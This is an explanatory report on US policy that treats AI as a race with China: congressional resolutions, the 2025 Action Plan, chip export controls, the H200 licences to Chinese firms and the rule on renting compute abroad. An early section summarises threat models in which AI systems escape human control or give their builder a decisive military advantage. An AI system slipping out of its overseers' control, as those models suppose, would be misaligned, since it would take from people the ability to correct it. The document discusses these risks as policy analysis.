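# Treating AI as a race the United States must win: resolutions, export rules, trade deals, safety and openness

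## How AI leadership became a goal of US policy

Since January 2025, the declared goal of the United States in artificial intelligence (AI) has been dominance, meaning a lasting lead over every other country. Earlier presidents of both parties also wanted the country to lead in AI, and Congress wrote the goal of leadership in AI research into law in 2020. The second Trump administration adopted the stronger word "dominance" and described AI as a race that someone will win, with China as the main rival. Officials now defend export rules for computer chips, trade deals, permits for data centres and limits on state AI laws largely by arguing that they would improve America's position in that race.

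Race framing is the practice of describing AI development as a contest between nations that one of them will win, and of judging policy by its effect on that contest. This framing implies that nations are the competitors, although companies build nearly all the leading systems. It also implies that a lead at some point will be decisive, since otherwise nobody could win. And it puts winning ahead of other goals, so a rule that makes AI safer or protects workers counts as a drawback whenever it slows the home country.

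*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the boldest argument for why it matters who leads in AI, which it calls the dominance doctrine. The doctrine predicts that AI systems will eventually do most of the work of AI research. The speed of progress would then depend on how good a country's existing systems are, so even a small lead would keep growing and nobody could close it. The leader would also use its systems for military purposes, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that work, and very large drone swarms. It could eventually disarm its rivals while suffering little harm itself, which supporters call a decisive strategic advantage. Some supporters hope to avoid using that advantage. They want a group of democracies to get clearly ahead and then negotiate from strength for limits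 on who may build such systems. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the paper, runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, so this summary comes from opponents of the doctrine, though it quotes supporters at length.

That whole argument depends on the leader keeping control of what it has built. People who accept the rest of it but doubt this premise arrive at what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine, which holds that the winner of the race loses along with everybody else. Many others expect AI to do much of the work that people now do while leaving the military balance and the economy recognisable. For them, a race in AI can only be familiar commercial rivalry, which is important but has no final winner. A politician who talks about winning may have any of these views in mind.

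### Three meanings of winning

It is equally unclear what a country must lead in to "win". It could be the best models, the most compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI), or the largest share of the world market. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the administration's main strategy document, uses all three meanings. It says America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", which is a claim about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It ties "America's path to AI dominance" to building more power generation, because data centres need very large amounts of electricity. It also aims to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world."

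Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, ran two of the meanings together when he defended the plan before a House subcommittee. As Siasat's *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action* reports, he told lawmakers that access to computing power and reliable energy would determine which countries lead. He also said that the American AI stack could become "the dominant stack worldwide". (The AI stack is the set of layers that companies sell together: chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications.)

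The three senses of winning can conflict, so a policy may advance one while setting back another. Much of the dispute over American AI policy is between people who all say they want to win. If an American company sells advanced chips to a Chinese one, America's share of the world chip market rises, but so does China's compute, which may lead to a better Chinese model. Similarly, an American developer may release an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download, run and modify. Free models spread fast, which helps if the aim is for the world to build on American technology, but Chinese developers can download them too.

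Chips come up in every version of the argument because training and running AI models depend on them. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of processors working for weeks or months, and serving it to millions of users takes many more. Unlike ideas and software, which cross borders easily, advanced chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, so a government can, at least in principle, count them, tax them or stop them at the border.

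No single country makes advanced AI chips from start to finish. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls the American company Nvidia the world's leading AI chipmaker, but Nvidia designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to others, as does its American competitor AMD. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. To print the finest circuit patterns, it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. South Korean companies provide much of the specialised memory. China has its own designer, Huawei, and its own manufacturer, SMIC, which has to work without ASML's best machines. An American lead in compute therefore depends partly on allies, and Washington needs their agreement to keep the technology from China.

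### From a Chinese plan to an American race

China's government stated its ambition in AI before the US government did. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to keep pace with the advanced countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center", in the usual English translation, by 2030. Beijing has written similar industrial strategies for many sectors, but Western readers took the 2030 date as a challenge. In February 2019 Trump signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI.

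Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It called for far more research funding and a policy of staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, which concerned the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Three days later he signed his own, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its title keeps the older word "leadership", but its policy clause uses a new one, committing the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told agencies to find anything they had done under Biden's order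 that might hinder this goal and to suspend, revise or rescind it. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order does not mention China. Its targets are domestic, namely existing rules and what Trump calls "engineered social agendas" in AI systems.

China came back in with the plan itself, which the White House released on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes it as treating AI dominance as a foundation of national security. In the White House's own summary, America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan has three pillars:

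- *Accelerate AI innovation.* The government is to remove regulation, encourage open-weight models and get AI into use across industry, federal agencies and the armed forces.
- *Build American AI infrastructure.* This means faster permits for chip factories and energy projects, a bigger grid, domestic chip manufacturing and a workforce to build it all. The comparison with China is explicit here: American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, the White House argues, while China has built out its grid.
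- *Lead in international AI diplomacy and security.* The government is to export American AI to allies, counter Chinese influence in international bodies and tighten export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or services to given countries or companies.

Despite its title, the plan includes items on making AI systems more interpretable, controllable and robust, on testing them, and on evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. It evidently treats safety work as compatible with racing. Its third pillar calls for exporting American technology to the world while keeping adversaries from "free-riding" on it. These aims are easy to agree on in principle but harder to apply, because someone has to decide which buyers count as adversaries.

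The case for urgency depends on the claim that the US lead is shrinking. Kratsios told the subcommittee that America held "a comfortable lead" in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024. He was asking Congress for legislation and money at the time, and did not say in which of the three senses the lead had shrunk.

### What binds and what does not

The most emphatic statements about dominance tend to appear in documents with little legal force. The weakest of these is the simple resolution, a statement of opinion by one chamber of Congress. The other chamber does not vote on it, the president does not sign it, and it has no force of law even if the chamber adopts it. S.Res. 490, a Senate resolution on AI, is a simple resolution.

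A statute is the strongest form a policy goal can take. Both chambers of Congress must pass it, and then either the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. It stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Few bills become law on their own, so members attach them to bills that Congress has to pass anyway, especially the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

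An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies under him. The last section of Trump's January 2025 order sets the standard limits. Agencies carry it out only as far as existing law and available money allow, and nobody can sue the government to enforce it. The next president can revoke an order with a signature. The legal database Counsel Stack lists such reversals in its notes to the 2020 AI statute, which remains in force. Biden's safety order lasted from October 2023 to January 2025. His order on AI infrastructure, signed six days before he left office, lasted until July 2025, when Trump revoked it on the day the Action Plan came out. The plan has less authority than an order because it only recommends actions to agencies.

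Export rules get less attention in speeches but have more legal force. The Commerce Department issues them under powers granted by Congress, and companies that break them risk fines and their managers risk prison. The administration can also change them quickly without a vote in Congress, as it did in December 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a fairly advanced chip, to approved Chinese customers. It did so again on 16 November 2026, when, as Lau and colleagues recount, Commerce issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in data centres abroad.

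The administration has used two kinds of agreement with other countries. A memorandum of understanding records what governments intend to do, and either side can drop it without breaking any law. The Technology Prosperity Deals on AI and other technologies that the United States signed with the UK, Japan and South Korea in 2025 are memoranda of this kind. An Agreement on Reciprocal Trade goes further. The partner makes commitments on digital trade, export controls and other matters in return for tariff terms, and these commitments are worded as obligations. The partner's main incentive to keep them is the prospect of higher US tariffs. A later president could let such an agreement lapse much more easily than a treaty the Senate had approved.

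### Politics in December 2026

Which of these instruments the government can use depends on who holds power, and that will change when the new Congress sits in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) calls the Senate result the party's biggest midterm gain there since 1958.

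Trump keeps his veto, however, so almost any new law will still need his support, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). He has promised to become "Mr. Veto", but added that there would probably be deals at some point. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. They will certainly gain the power to investigate and more influence over must-pass bills. The president still controls executive orders, export rules and trade agreements.

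The outgoing Congress has one large decision left, which is whether to include limits on chip exports in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Republican speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both support including them. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety wants to curb the dangers of AI while keeping America's lead, so the change of majority does not mean that Congress has turned against AI leadership as a goal.

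Americans are uneasy about AI but more divided about the race with China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China, Republicans more often than Democrats. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most said the country must develop AI faster than China does, while also wanting development to slow down. The US could do both only if China also slowed down, or if the American lead were large enough to give up some of it.

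*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were divided on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. The president has sided with them and resisted calls for a slowdown, including some from the heads of AI companies, arguing that China would gain.

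The election is weaker evidence on this point than it looks. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, cites an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a major factor, and 76% said they would oppose one in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most voters expect AI to do more harm than good. But data centres also raise concerns about electricity bills and about what gets built nearby. Someone can vote against one and still want America to beat China, though it is hard to see how America would get the compute if every community voted that way.

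The debate over AI leadership includes four positions, none of which belongs to one party. Some people think America will win through its technology, by keeping the best chips from China, selling American systems to everybody else, or both. Others think American companies will win if federal and state governments regulate them less. A third group wants the lead for safety reasons, reasoning that a country or company that is ahead has time to slow down and take care when the systems become dangerous. A fourth group rejects the race framing altogether, either because they see no finish line or because they think racing is itself the danger.

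## What the congressional resolutions say

On 6 November 2025 Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, and Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, proposed a resolution declaring that the United States must achieve and keep dominance in AI. The resolution, the U.S. Senate's *S.Res. 490* (2025), lays out the race argument in under a thousand words, with fourteen premises followed by eight clauses for the Senate to adopt. The Senate has not voted on it.

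The printed version lists Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Amy Klobuchar among its sponsors. The press release from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), adds Republican Roger Wicker and Democrat Jeanne Shaheen, for a total of three sponsors from each party. Cotton chairs the Intelligence Committee, Wicker chairs the Armed Services Committee, and Shaheen is the leading Democrat on Foreign Relations. The Senate sent the resolution to the Foreign Relations Committee, and in mid-2026 the tracking service BillTrack50 still listed that referral as the last action. The resolution will lapse if the Senate does not act on it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

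### The argument of S.Res. 490

The sponsors write that AI will be one of the defining technologies of the century. They argue that dominance in it would give America an advantage in military power, wealth, science and influence, which it could use to shape the world along democratic lines. They cite China's 2030 target as evidence that it wants the same position.

The resolutions say that talent, energy and compute, among other things, will decide the contest. They concede that China has advantages in energy and talent, and claim a clear American lead only in compute. They put that lead at 43 to 120 times China's output of computing power. They add that China has invested more than $200 billion since 2014 but still relies on American chips, which it buys legally or smuggles.

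The policy follows from this. If compute is America's one clear advantage, and China cannot make enough advanced chips for itself, then the quickest way for America to lose its lead would be to supply them. In the eight clauses, the Senate would:

1. affirm that American primacy in AI is a "national imperative";
2. commend the White House's AI Action Plan, including its view that keeping advanced compute from adversaries is a matter of national security;
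3. applaud the government's efforts to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and affirm the importance of continuing them;
4. recognise China's attempts to overtake American frontier models, and to spread its own models around the world, as a "clear and imminent threat";
5. insist that American companies build the most powerful supercomputers and the next generation of models, and build them in the United States;
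6. call on the government to make sure that American companies get the best chips ahead of buyers in China and other arms-embargoed countries;
7. emphasise exporting the full AI stack to allies and partners, while restricting access to the most sophisticated chips and models;
8. assert the need to prioritise investment in energy, telecommunications and physical infrastructure.

The list includes all three meanings of winning, and the sponsors don't rank them. They come closest to acknowledging that the three can conflict in the seventh clause, where they ask the government both to sell and to withhold. But they name no partner countries and set no threshold for a "most sophisticated" chip, so an official could cite the clause either to approve a sale or to block it.

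The sponsors concede that China is ahead in talent but propose nothing to catch up. Their last premise is that American companies need access to energy, compute and talent, yet the clauses deal with energy and compute and do not mention talent, immigration or education. The sponsors also give no source for their statement that China acknowledges its shortage of computing power. They treat it as settled that export controls have held back Chinese chipmaking, which opponents of the controls dispute.

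Allies have a small part in the resolutions. The sponsors quote the Action Plan as declaring it "imperative that the United States win this race", but Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) gives the plan's wording as "the United States and its allies". The sponsors don't mark the omission. It may be a slip, as the drafters also misspelled Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's name. But it fits the rest of the text, in which allies appear as customers for the AI stack and Taiwan's manufacturers as partners of American chip companies. Coons' office gives allies more credit in its press release, which says South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands also have a share in America's lead in chips.

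In that release, Coons says he fears a Chinese lead would mean better Chinese weapons, more cyberattacks on American industry and long-term damage to the economy. Cotton argues that winning will be critical to security and prosperity for decades. Neither says what would count as winning, though Coons wants a future in which American companies build frontier systems in America and the armed forces have what they need.

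### What the House adopted in 2020

Congress has written about AI leadership in quite different terms. On 8 December 2020, late in Trump's first term, the Democratic-controlled House adopted *H.Res. 1250* (2020), a statement of the principles that should guide a national AI strategy. According to the Congressional Record (2020), Democrat Paul Tonko asked that six committees give up their right to consider the text first. The House then adopted it by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, which shows only that no member present chose to object. S.Res. 490 has not been adopted.

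The House listed five principles: global leadership; a prepared workforce; national security; effective research and development; and ethics, reduced bias, fairness and privacy. Leadership comes first but gets one sentence, while the other four get several paragraphs each.

| | House resolution, adopted December 2020 | Senate resolution, introduced November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | A rival with a 2030 goal. Restrict its access to sensitive technology, but talk to it about AI safety and crisis communications | A "clear and imminent threat". Deny it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. No mention of talks |
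| Allies | Partners in research, common standards and preventing misuse | Buyers of the American AI stack |
| Safety and ethics | Ethics, fairness and privacy form one of five principles. Better testing, and guidelines for ethical use | No mention |
| Research | More federal funding, and possibly a national computing and data resource | Praise for America's past lead. No request for funding |
| Workforce | Education, retraining, changes to federal hiring, and recruitment of researchers from abroad | Talent named as a Chinese advantage. No proposal |
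| Who should build AI | Government, universities and companies together, with help for small firms and joint teams with like-minded countries | American companies, in the United States |

In 2020, House members quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and they described export and investment controls, including on semiconductors, as important tools against China and Russia. In the same section they asked the government to engage both countries on "shared concerns about artificial intelligence safety" and to set up procedures for communicating in a crisis. They evidently thought the United States could withhold chips from a rival and still work with it to avoid accidents. In 2025 the senators kept the policy of withholding chips but left out the cooperation on safety.

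The wording has changed since 2020. The House resolution that year did not use "race" or "dominance". S.Res. 490 does not use "safety", "ethics", "privacy", "workforce", "standards" or "risk". Coons does mention safety in the press release, but he means the country's safety from a stronger China, which he thinks depends on winning.

It is easy to read too much into these missing words. S.Res. 490 is about keeping a lead, and mostly about chips, while the House text is more than twice as long and sets out principles for a whole national strategy. Senators can also take up a subject elsewhere. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), for example, lists a separate Klobuchar bill against AI scams. The Action Plan that the sponsors commend does include safety work. The two texts also come from different chambers and different authors, so comparing them can't show that anybody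 changed their mind.

But the sponsors listed more than chips when they described what American leadership requires. They included telecommunications, power supply and the spread of Chinese models, and left out safety. The House's own list in 2020 had included reliable testing and trustworthy systems. The omission is therefore fair evidence of how senators now argue for dominance, though not of what any one of them thinks about the dangers of AI.

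### Uses of a text without legal force

In a June 2026 floor speech, *Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders complained that Congress had not passed one significant law on the effects of AI. When Congress passes so few laws, members use resolutions to show where a majority might exist, back particular wording for bills, and pressure the president.

S.Res. 490 shows that senators of both parties want an American lead. That agreement was still visible at a June 2026 Senate Banking Committee hearing with "American Dominance" in its title. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Republican Jim Banks said there that no contest mattered more to America's future than beating China in AI. But agreement on the goal settles few policy questions. Roll Call found members citing the race in support of faster permits, more coal power, lighter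 regulation and stricter export controls. Republican Blake Moore told a House hearing that talk of the race had become commonplace, and he worried that members kept repeating the phrase without a strategy. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that politicians use the story of a race to "unlock" policies that need to be judged on their own merits.

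The resolution took some of its wording from a bill. The Senate had already passed a defence bill that would make chip companies offer their AI chips to American buyers before selling to countries of concern, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025), and the resolution's sixth clause restates that idea. The House's defence bill had no such provision, and negotiators from the two chambers still had to settle the matter, so the resolution's sponsors were probably trying to strengthen the Senate's position. Nvidia opposed the provision, calling it a solution to "a problem that does not exist."

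Some of the sponsors also proposed binding legislation. On the same day as the resolution, Banks introduced a bill to give American buyers priority, with Coons, Cotton and McCormick among the cosponsors, according to Deheap's *Proposed AI and cybersecurity legislation*. The White House opposed the idea, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) describes Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren reworking it the following February. On 4 December 2025 Coons and Republican Pete Ricketts proposed a stronger bill. It would order the Commerce Department to refuse licences for at least 30 months for any chip more powerful than those already allowed to China and other adversaries, as Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) explains. TechInformed adds that the department would have to brief Congress a month before any later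 rule change took effect. The bill would stop the president from lifting the existing limits, which Coons's resolution had only asked senators to applaud.

The president was the obvious audience for S.Res. 490. Trump had said that he might let China buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, which Coons called a "tragic mistake". Days before the senators acted, Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he would not allow it. The praise for the Action Plan therefore looks like a tactic. By quoting the White House's words about denying compute to adversaries, the sponsors could present any loosening of the chip restrictions as a departure from Trump's policy, which is more awkward for him than a departure from theirs.

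The administration agreed to the H200 sales to China in December 2025, about a month after the senators had urged it to keep withholding advanced chips. An official could have argued that the decision was consistent with the seventh clause, which covers only the "most sophisticated" chips, because the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best. The decision is much harder to reconcile with the third clause, which refers to "advanced chips" generally. The administration did not have to follow either clause, but its decision let opponents use the race argument against it. In January 2026 Gregory Meeks, the leading Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the consensus that America must lead in AI and accused the administration of giving away the country's advantages by bargaining over export controls in tariff talks.

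### Resolutions, letters and bills with other priorities

Members of the same Congress have introduced AI resolutions with quite different concerns. The one that has gone furthest is about banks and housing. Republican Bryan Steil and Democrat Stephen Lynch submitted H.Res. 1007 in January 2026, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 54 to 0, according to LegiList's *HRES 1007*. It reached the House calendar in March. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1007*, as introduced, opens by citing the "significant opportunities as well as risks" of generative AI in those industries. Its sponsors also want the Financial Services Committee to take a leading role in making policy on the subject, which may help explain the committee's unanimous vote.

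Two other House resolutions put protection or inclusion first. H.Res. 836, from October 2025, calls for a regional AI strategy in the Americas that would counter bias against marginalised groups, according to BillTrack50's *US HRes836*. H.Res. 963, introduced that December, condemns antisemitic content on AI platforms and urges "robust, transparent safeguards", according to Congress Docket's *H.Res. 963*.

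In the Senate, S.Res. 598 of February 2026 condemns Trump's decision to allow exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. Its full title, given in The Lobby News' *A resolution condemning and calling for the reversal of President Trump's decision*, cites risks to national security and an Emirati deal to buy a large stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. S.Res. 490 leaves this dispute open, because senators who agree to sell the AI stack to "allies and partners" can still disagree about whether the Emirates qualifies.

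None of these resolutions is about working with China on safety, which the House recommended in 2020, but some members have made that case in other ways. In April 2026 Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together to discuss AI as an "existential threat", which Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes as a break with both parties' approach. By September, seventeen Democratic senators had written to Trump before his meeting with Xi Jinping, asking him to seek common rules for testing advanced systems and to consider a mutual pause in developing them, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

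Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley of California went further and proposed a law. According to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*, their bill would direct the administration to negotiate binding safeguards with China, with independent audits and ways to verify compliance, and to set up a hotline for AI emergencies. It would also authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. Liccardo argues that "no human wins a race to superintelligence that exceeds human control". The bill would bar participants in the talks from sharing trade secrets or sensitive security information, and would require the Commerce Department to seek protection against distillation, a way of training one model to reproduce the abilities of another.

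In January, Meeks attacked the administration for weakening America's position in the AI race. In September, he led 26 Democrats in urging AI diplomacy with China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). He also has a bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. Together, his positions are close to what the House adopted in 2020.

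## Denying chips to China or selling American AI to the world

When Meeks accused the administration of giving away America's advantages in AI, he assumed that selling chips to China weakens the American position. Nvidia and some of Trump's officials think it can strengthen that position. In their view, America stays ahead by getting everyone, including Chinese companies, to build on American technology. Each camp presents its policy as the way to dominance, and since January 2025 the government has leaned first towards one and then towards the other.

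### The case for denial

People who want to keep chips from China argue, as the sponsors of S.Res. 490 do, that China is short of compute. An American chip sold to a Chinese company therefore probably adds to China's total instead of replacing a Chinese chip, and each sale narrows the American lead. Republican Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a similar argument in June 2026 at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Senator Jim Banks' *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026) reports that Mast called America's advanced chips the "keystone in this archway" and said the United States could pull further ahead by keeping them from China.

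Mast also assumes that compute sold for civilian use in China will end up serving the military, because the same chips can do both jobs. If he is right, there is little point in vetting individual Chinese buyers. Banks drew that conclusion at the same event. He hoped the United States would "never send" its AI chips to China, and compared selling them to giving an enemy your best weapons during a war. Democrats Coons and Warren support much the same policy. Warren would also stop sales of chipmaking equipment and have every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell which country it goes to, according to Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland.

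Another argument for denial is that TSMC can make only so many advanced chips in a year, so a chip that goes to China may be one that an American company wanted and could not get. The GAIN AI Act, a bill Banks introduced in November 2025 to give American buyers priority, was based on this argument.

The two arguments lead to different laws, although the same senators often make both. The GAIN AI Act would have let Nvidia sell chips to China if American companies already had all they wanted. Someone worried about the Chinese military would still want to forbid those sales.

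### The case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that a ban would mostly help his Chinese rival, Huawei. Chinese developers who could not buy from Nvidia would have to buy from Huawei, which could use the revenue and experience to improve its chips and eventually sell them abroad. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, reports that Huang repeated this argument under closed-door questioning in Congress on 1 December 2026, and calls it the strongest one the China hawks still have to answer.

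Software makes the argument more plausible. Most AI developers write their programs with Nvidia's programming tools, and moving that work to another company's chips takes time and money, so developers who start on Nvidia chips tend to stay with them. In a July 2025 television interview, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended selling China what he called Nvidia's fourth-best chip, saying he wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to the American technology stack.

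The Business Times also reports that supporters of sales say revenue from legal sales pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. They also argue that because chips are smuggled despite existing controls, there is no reason to expect tighter ones to hold.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American chips if the United States keeps selling them. The Chinese government can see the danger of dependence as well as Lutnick can, and it wants its own chip industry whatever the United States decides. It can favour Huawei with subsidies, purchasing rules and informal pressure on Chinese buyers. American sales might then only slow Huawei down, while Chinese developers used American chips in the meantime.

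The choice between the two cases depends largely on how long the contest will last. If a small lead will keep growing, as supporters of the dominance doctrine predict, a few years of Chinese scarcity could decide the contest, and it would hardly matter if Huawei became a strong competitor in the 2030s. If AI is instead an ordinary industry in which companies will compete for decades, protecting Huawei from competition is a serious drawback. Oddly, Mast and Banks called the race "indefinite", an assumption that better supports Huang's case. Mast's solution is to deny China the tools for making chips as well, so that Huawei couldn't meet demand however many customers it had.

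Trump's position lies between the two camps. He has repeatedly supported keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China, as Eastland notes, along with the newer Vera Rubin chips. But he has allowed sales of the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell. This policy limits the quality of each chip but not the number sold. The number also matters, because a buyer can often make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and engineering.

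### Policy since 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, set different levels of access to chips for different countries. Close allies could buy fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and would not enforce it, but it did not introduce a replacement at the time. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares this to throwing out a working toaster before buying a new one.

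The first big decision about China concerned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within Biden's limits. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it would need licences to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the trade. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. They cited security worries, but evidently did not want Lutnick's plan to work.

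Congress was moving the other way. The Senate had put a version of the GAIN AI Act into its defence bill for fiscal year 2026, but Nvidia led a lobbying effort against it with White House backing, and the final bill left it out. According to Eastland, Banks later told Huang at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the measure. Huang said at the hearing that the highest-end chips should go to American companies, and that he did not know the details of the bill.

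In December 2025, soon after the GAIN AI Act's removal, Trump agreed to the H200 sales, and the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department wrote the new policy into a rule in January 2026. Officials had previously denied licences for such chips by default, but under the rule they judged each application on its merits, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* explains. The department said the rule also added significant national security requirements.

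Chinese customers had some part in discussing those requirements. Commerce shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia in early 2026, and Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments. The companies sent back edits, which Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter explained on a call with US agencies. This account comes from a congressional summary of Teter's testimony, described in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Nobody has established whether Commerce adopted any of the changes. The department replied that its agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants, and that the final conditions protected national security.

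In November 2026, Mast used his powers under the export control statute to publish the licence records, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Commerce approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent got permission for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

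All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for over 30 percent of the approved chips. Outlook India reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had carried out a serious security review. However, according to Inquisitr, the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to the list only after Commerce had cleared their licences.

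Although the policy caused a year of argument, hardly any chips shipped under it in its first seven months. None of the approved chips had reached a customer by May 2026, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Mast's committee that shipments had started but were very few. Nvidia says the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it has since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. It is unclear from the records whether American conditions, Chinese pressure on buyers or something else limited the trade.

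A scandal at Nvidia then changed the politics. In late October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. US authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, Huang admitted an affair with the former executive and resigned, but regained his job 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. He says he never believed she was a spy. China denies that she is one, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

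Huang had been the most effective advocate for chip sales, and after the affair Republican leaders who had mostly stayed quiet about the H200 called for new limits. The affair is not evidence about whether the sales help America. According to Meeks, Huang also conceded under questioning on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

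### Renting compute abroad

Chinese companies can use chips without owning them or having them in China. As Washington tightened its rules in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. Data centres there rented compute to companies in China. Since October 2023 American rules had forbidden exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it was unclear whether renting counted.

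On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, filed a rule against this practice. It took effect three days later. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". Several linked data centres can count as one, so an operator can't escape the rule by splitting a cluster into smaller sites (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

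BIS calculates a chip's processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its processing performance is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 750 H200s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. The approvals of the previous winter were much larger. Commerce licensed 150,000 chips for Tencent, which is about 200 times the threshold if all of them were H200s.

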